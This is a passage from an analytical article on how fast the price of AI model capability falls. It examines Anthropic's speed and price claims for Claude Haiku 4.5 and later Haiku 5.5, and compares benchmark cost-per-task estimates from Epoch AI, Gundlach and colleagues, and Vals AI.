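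These results come from one benchmark and one harness, and OpenAI's models may suit that harness unusually well. On Princeton's 50-task sample, GPT-5 solved only 12% of the tasks for $57.58 in a harness where Haiku 4.5 with thinking solved 44% for $65.31. Haiku 4.5 was still clearly cheaper than Sonnet 4.5, which matters to customers who have already built their tools around Claude.

### Whether it was twice as fast

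Anthropic's claim that Haiku 4.5 has "more than twice the speed" of Sonnet 4 is right if speed means tokens per second. In data that Dataconomy republished in April 2026, Haiku 4.5 produced about 114 tokens per second on Anthropic's service, 2.8 times Sonnet 4's rate of about 41. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis measured Haiku 4.5 at 108 tokens per second with thinking and 94 without, both more than twice the earlier Sonnet 4 figure.

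With thinking on, though, Haiku 4.5 took 15.6 seconds to begin its answer in the April data, compared with 1.2 seconds for Sonnet 4 without thinking. Haiku 4.5 then generated 114 tokens per second and Sonnet 4 generated 41, so the two would finish together on an answer of roughly 920 tokens, or several hundred words. Sonnet 4 would finish first on anything shorter. With thinking off, Haiku 4.5 also starts after about a second, so it should finish first at any length. Anthropic recommended the model for chat assistants and customer service, which mostly involve short answers, so the advertised speed depends on leaving thinking off.

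The advantage was also smaller on whole coding tasks. In Vals AI's runs, Haiku 4.5 took 4m02s and Sonnet 4.5 took 6m01s, so Haiku was 1.5 times as fast. Haiku 4.5 writes about three times as many tokens per second as Sonnet 4.5, which Dataconomy's *Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Non-reasoning)* lists at 38 tokens per second. Haiku 4.5 lost some of that lead by using more tokens, and presumably more because commands and tests take the same time to run with either model. One customer that Anthropic quoted at the launch said Haiku 4.5 was "up to 4-5 times faster than Sonnet 4.5", a much larger advantage than Vals AI measured.

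Sonnet 4 took 7m07s per task in Vals AI's earlier test with SWE-agent, which would make Haiku 4.5 about 1.8 times as fast. This is weak evidence because times vary widely between set-ups. For example, GPT-5 took almost 39 minutes per task when Vals AI ran it in SWE-agent, ten times as long as in the later harness. If Sonnet 4 took fewer steps than Sonnet 4.5, it may well have finished in less than 6m01s in the later harness, which would make Haiku 4.5 less than 1.5 times as fast.

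The choice of provider can matter as much as the choice of model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run Haiku 4.5 on their own cloud services. Artificial Analysis measured 138 tokens per second on Amazon's service and 95 on Anthropic's. It estimates in *Claude 4.5 Haiku (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* that a task from the Intelligence Index takes 2.2 minutes on Amazon's service and 3.6 on Google's, though both charge the same list price per token.

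### Why the cheapest Claude became more expensive

The increase in Haiku prices came with Claude 3.5 Haiku, released to developers in November 2024 at $1/$5, four times Claude 3 Haiku's $0.25/$1.25. Willison (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, called this "a small surprise", since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had replaced the previous Sonnet at the same price. Anthropic cut the price to $0.80/$4 a month later, then returned to $1/$5 with Haiku 4.5.

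Anthropic said it raised the price of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2024 "to reflect its increase in intelligence", because in final tests the model had beaten Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous flagship, on many benchmarks. Anthropic therefore based the price partly on what the model could do, regardless of what it cost to run.

The cheapest current model can cost more while a given capability costs less because "Haiku" names a position in Anthropic's range, and the models in that position keep getting more capable. For a job with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, a customer who always bought the newest Haiku would have paid $0.38 with Claude 3 Haiku and $1.50 with Haiku 4.5. A customer who needed the ability of Claude 3 Opus would have paid $22.50 with that model, at $15/$75, and $1.50 with Claude 3.5 Haiku at its launch price, if the smaller model was as good for the job.

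Customers with simple jobs did not have to pay for ability they didn't need. As Willison noted in October 2025, both older Haiku models were still on sale at their old prices, and other companies sold small models for much less, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 nano at $0.05/$0.40. Anthropic eventually returned to that part of the market with Haiku 5.5, which it lists at $0.10/$0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, less than half the price of the original Claude 3 Haiku.

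## How fast the same capability gets cheaper

Anthropic's claim about Haiku 4.5 implies a rate. The model came out 146 days after Sonnet 4, and 365 days contain 2.5 periods of that length. If coding at Sonnet 4's level became three times cheaper in one period and the price kept falling at the same pace, it would fall by a factor of 3^2.5, or about 16, in a year. In general:

annual price decline = (old price / new price)^(365 / days between them)

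Because of the exponent, small changes in the inputs have large effects on the result:

| Assumption | Price falls by a factor of | Days | Annual decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price, as Anthropic claimed | 3 | 146 | 16-fold |
| Cost per task halves | 2 | 146 | 6-fold |
| Cost per task stays the same | 1 | 146 | None |
| List price, if Haiku 4.5 had come out 60 days later | 3 | 206 | 7-fold |
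| List price, measured on 6 October 2026 | 3 | 502 | 2-fold |

Developers who switched from Sonnet 4 to Haiku 4.5 for long coding tasks probably saved between nothing and half of what they had been spending, so the price of a finished task fell at a rate between zero and 6-fold a year. The last row shows that the rate also depends on when it is measured. Prices fall in steps, and Anthropic made its comparison on the day of a drop. It then kept Haiku 4.5 at $1/$5 for almost a year, so the annual rate of decline since Sonnet 4 shrank each month.

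Anthropic also chose the older model for the comparison. Opus 4 was released on the same day as Sonnet 4 at five times the price. Measured from Opus 4, the list price fell 15-fold in 146 days, or about 870-fold a year. That rate is misleading, because a buyer in May 2025 could have had the same score from Sonnet 4. Since the rate depends so heavily on which older model is chosen, a single pair of models from one company can't establish a trend.

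### An earlier pair of Claude models

Anthropic's earlier claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku beat Claude 3 Opus on many benchmarks implies a much faster fall in price. Opus came out in March 2024, and Claude 3.5 Haiku reached developers eight months later at a fifteenth of the list price. That is equivalent to a fall of 15^1.5, or about 58-fold, a year, well over three times the rate for Haiku 4.5.

That figure also depends on the date used. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Haiku under its announcement date, 22 October 2024, but at the lower price that Anthropic introduced in December. This gives a rate of about 100-fold, but using the December date as well gives about 50-fold.

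The choice of older model affects the rate even more. In an announcement that Willison (2024) quoted, Anthropic said Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 40.6% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of many agents built on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That Sonnet was four and a half months old and cost $3/$15. Comparing the two models gives a threefold fall in price, or about 19-fold a year, which is close to the 16-fold for Haiku 4.5, though Anthropic chose both coding comparisons.

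### Three broader estimates

Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem in March 2025 by following many models across six benchmarks. For each benchmark, it took the score of a well-known model, found the models that later reached that score at a lower price per token, and fitted a line to the logarithm of the price. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the first price was GPT-4's $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, beat GPT-4's score at $0.12. Epoch AI's fitted line falls 40-fold a year, although the two end points alone give about 26-fold.

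Across the benchmarks and scores, the price of reaching a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest decline appears to be for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, where the trend is based on only four models over seven months. The slowest seems to be for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, over 18 months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were also the most recent and might not last.

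Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, a paper first released in November 2025 and revised the following March, found a much slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. They priced whole benchmark runs, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time. They then fitted this equation:

log(cost of the run) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

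The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The key parameter, c, is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost at a fixed score. The main estimate leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer who cared only about that benchmark would have had no reason to choose it. Including every model makes the estimated decline slower by almost a factor of two.

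Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for disagreeing with Epoch AI. Newer models, especially those that reason at length, use more tokens, so the price per token falls faster than the cost of the work. Haiku 4.5 is an example. Gundlach and colleagues' data also start in April 2024, after an early period when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and include almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI's.

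Part of the gap also comes from comparing an average with extremes. When Gundlach and colleagues split GPQA Diamond into bands by score, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Both groups found that the price of a high score falls much faster than that of a low one.

The paper has little evidence on coding. Its SWE-bench Verified estimate rests on 21 data points from 19 models, compared with 138 points from 93 models for GPQA Diamond. The SWE-bench Verified average is similar to the others, but its margin of error is much wider.

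Two other coding benchmarks point to a faster decline. WeirdML has 19 unusual machine-learning problems, and Aider Polyglot has 225 exercises in six programming languages. Both record the cost of each run, so they also account for token use. On WeirdML, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, or fell about 64-fold a year. Reaching GPT-4's score cost about 60 cents per task in 2023 and 0.14 cents two years later.

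That rate depends on how the line is fitted. For WeirdML, reasonable choices give price halving times of 1.7 to 2.4 months, or declines of roughly 33- to 146-fold a year. For Aider Polyglot, which has only about a year of data, halving times range from 1.0 to 2.4 months, and the fastest would mean a decline of more than 3,000-fold a year. The WeirdML data also include 2023, and the decline for each score starts from the first model to reach it, which was often expensive.

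The 5- to 10-fold estimate is the safest of the three for budgeting coding work, because it is based on the cost of the work over a recent period. Haiku 4.5's list price fell faster than that trend, but its cost per task probably fell at about the same rate or more slowly, so by this standard it was not an unusually large step.

### What makes the price fall

Three things could lower the price of a fixed score: models that need less computation, cheaper hardware, and smaller profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues separate them by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that host the same model compete on price, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. The price trend for these models should therefore mostly exclude changes in margins. After adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, the researchers find that prices still drop about 3-fold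 a year. They attribute this to algorithmic progress, a broad category that includes better training data, training small models on the output of large ones, and designs that use only part of the model for each token.

If the total is 5- to 10-fold, hardware and competition together account for a factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3. The paper estimates the effect of competition by comparing closed models with open-weight models, because open-weight prices fell a little more slowly. It could not make these estimates for SWE-bench Verified because nearly all the models with usable data were closed.

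At 3-fold a year, algorithmic progress would cut costs by a factor of about 1.6 in 146 days. The rest of Anthropic's threefold cut in list price would have to come from elsewhere, and some of it probably came from using a smaller model that compensates for its size by generating more tokens.

### Why the best models cost more to run

Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, as the models got bigger and reasoned for longer. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending, but the share was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

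As with the rising price of Haiku, this is compatible with a falling price for a fixed score, because the best model keeps changing.

Anthropic's larger models followed the same pattern in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a cost of $2.29 per task for Sonnet 5, about twice that of Sonnet 4.6, although the list price had not changed (The Decoder, *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases*). Opus 5.5 has a lower list price than Opus 4.8 ($4/$20 vs. $5/$25), but it cost $5.98 per task, compared with $1.97 for Opus 4.8 three months earlier (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*). Artificial Analysis changed some of the tests in between, so the size of that increase is uncertain.

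### Haiku 5.5 and the price war at the bottom

Haiku 4.5's price stayed the same for 357 days. On 7 October 2026, Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 at $0.10/$0.50, a tenth of Haiku 4.5's price. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) noted that this matched the price of GPT-6 Luna, the low-cost model OpenAI had launched two weeks earlier. Two companies with different models and hardware are unlikely to have identical costs, so competition probably influenced the price.

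The tenfold cut overstates the saving for three reasons. First, the low price applies only to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Above that, Anthropic charges $0.50/$2.50 for the whole request, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens costs 1 cent and one of 101,000 costs just over 5 cents. Aleinikov (2026) calculated in *Claude Haiku 5.5 vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Opus 5.5* that splitting a 150,000-token document in two makes it about 4.7 times cheaper to summarize. A coding agent can't split its work so easily. Once its conversation passes 100,000 tokens, every later step costs more unless the harness shortens the conversation. GPT-6 Luna's price doesn't rise until 272,000 tokens, and then only to $0.20/$0.75.

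Second, Haiku 5.5 has a new tokenizer, which splits text into smaller tokens than the one in Haiku 4.5. Willison found that one long prompt came to about 1.25 times as many tokens as with Haiku 4.5, and Aleinikov puts the increase at about 30%. Text that came to 80,000 tokens with Haiku 4.5 can therefore reach the 100,000-token limit.

Third, Haiku 5.5 always reasons before it answers. A customer who ran Haiku 4.5 with thinking off will also pay for reasoning tokens, although a new effort setting can limit them.

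Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model*, reports that Anthropic estimates an average saving of 75%. After accounting for the larger token counts, short prompts cost about 87% less and long ones about 36% less. The average would be 75% if long prompts accounted for about a quarter of customers' spending on Haiku 4.5. That share is plausible even though Anthropic said about 90% of requests were under the limit, because the remaining requests were the largest.

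A 75% saving in 357 days is a decline of about 4-fold a year, and the full tenfold cut is a decline of about 10-fold a year. Both figures understate how fast the price of Haiku 4.5's level of ability fell, because Haiku 5.5 is far better. *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) reproduces results from Anthropic in which Haiku 5.5 scored 39.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long tasks in a command-line terminal, and Haiku 4.5 scored 0.0%.

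Haiku 5.5 also lets us measure the price decline from Sonnet 4 over a longer period. If Haiku 5.5 codes at least as well as Sonnet 4, which seems safe to assume given how far it is ahead of Haiku 4.5, the list price of that ability fell 30-fold in 503 days. That is 12-fold a year, or about 10-fold after allowing for the tokenizer. This rate is lower than the one over Anthropic's original 146 days and is near the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found.

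### Haiku 5.5 against an older Opus

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, allows a direct comparison between Haiku 5.5 and a larger Claude model. With tools such as web search, Haiku 5.5 scored 57.4%, according to Rijo, while Anthropic (2026) reported 53.0% for Opus 4.6. Longterm Wiki's *Claude Opus 4.5* dates the release of Opus 4.6 to 5 February 2026, and Dubach's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives its list price as $5/$25. Haiku 5.5's list price was 50 times lower after 244 days, a rate of about 350-fold a year.

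This figure resembles those at the top of Epoch AI's range and has the same weaknesses. It comes from one pair of models and compares prices per token without accounting for how many tokens each model needed. The tools may also have differed. The figure doesn't extend to coding, where the published scores aren't comparable. Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an older version of the test that Haiku 5.5 took.

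### What other companies charged for the same score

The cost of a finished coding task fell further outside Anthropic. By 1 September 2026, 321 days after Haiku 4.5's release, Vals AI had tested several cheap models on SWE-bench Verified in the same harness:

| Model | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Tokens per task | Annual decline from Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | $0.37 | 2.01 million | |
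| MiMo V2.5 | 71.0% | $0.01 | 0.98 million | 61-fold |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.8% | $0.01 | 1.07 million | 61-fold |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 92.0% | $0.02 | 0.79 million | 28-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | $0.04 | 0.78 million | 13-fold |

The declines are calculated using 1 September as the end date for all four newer models, which came out earlier, so the true rates are somewhat higher. Rounding matters more. A cost listed as $0.01 could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 cents, so the decline for DeepSeek V4 Flash could be anywhere from about 40-fold to 130-fold. Contamination may also have raised some of the newer models' scores.

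Unlike Haiku 4.5, these models did not offset a lower price per token by using more tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna cost about nine times less than Haiku 4.5 because it used 2.6 times fewer tokens and each token cost 3.6 times less. GLM 5.3 Flash was cheap but slow, taking more than an hour per task.

Starting from Haiku 4.5 makes the price decline look faster, because GPT-5 already solved slightly more tasks for $0.27 each in August 2025. Measured from GPT-5, the price falls 22-fold a year to DeepSeek V4 Flash and 6-fold a year to GPT-5.6 Luna. For a developer satisfied with GPT-5 mini's score of 60.8%, which cost 5 cents a task in August 2025, the fall to 1 cent is only about 4.5-fold a year. Even on one benchmark in one harness, the rate depends on the score the developer needs and the cheapest way to get it at the start.

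The saving also depends on being willing to switch to another company's models. Vals AI's list includes Claude models released up to the summer of 2026, and none of them cost less per task than Haiku 4.5. For a developer who used only Claude, the cheapest way to get Haiku 4.5's score cost the same in September 2026 as it had eleven months earlier.
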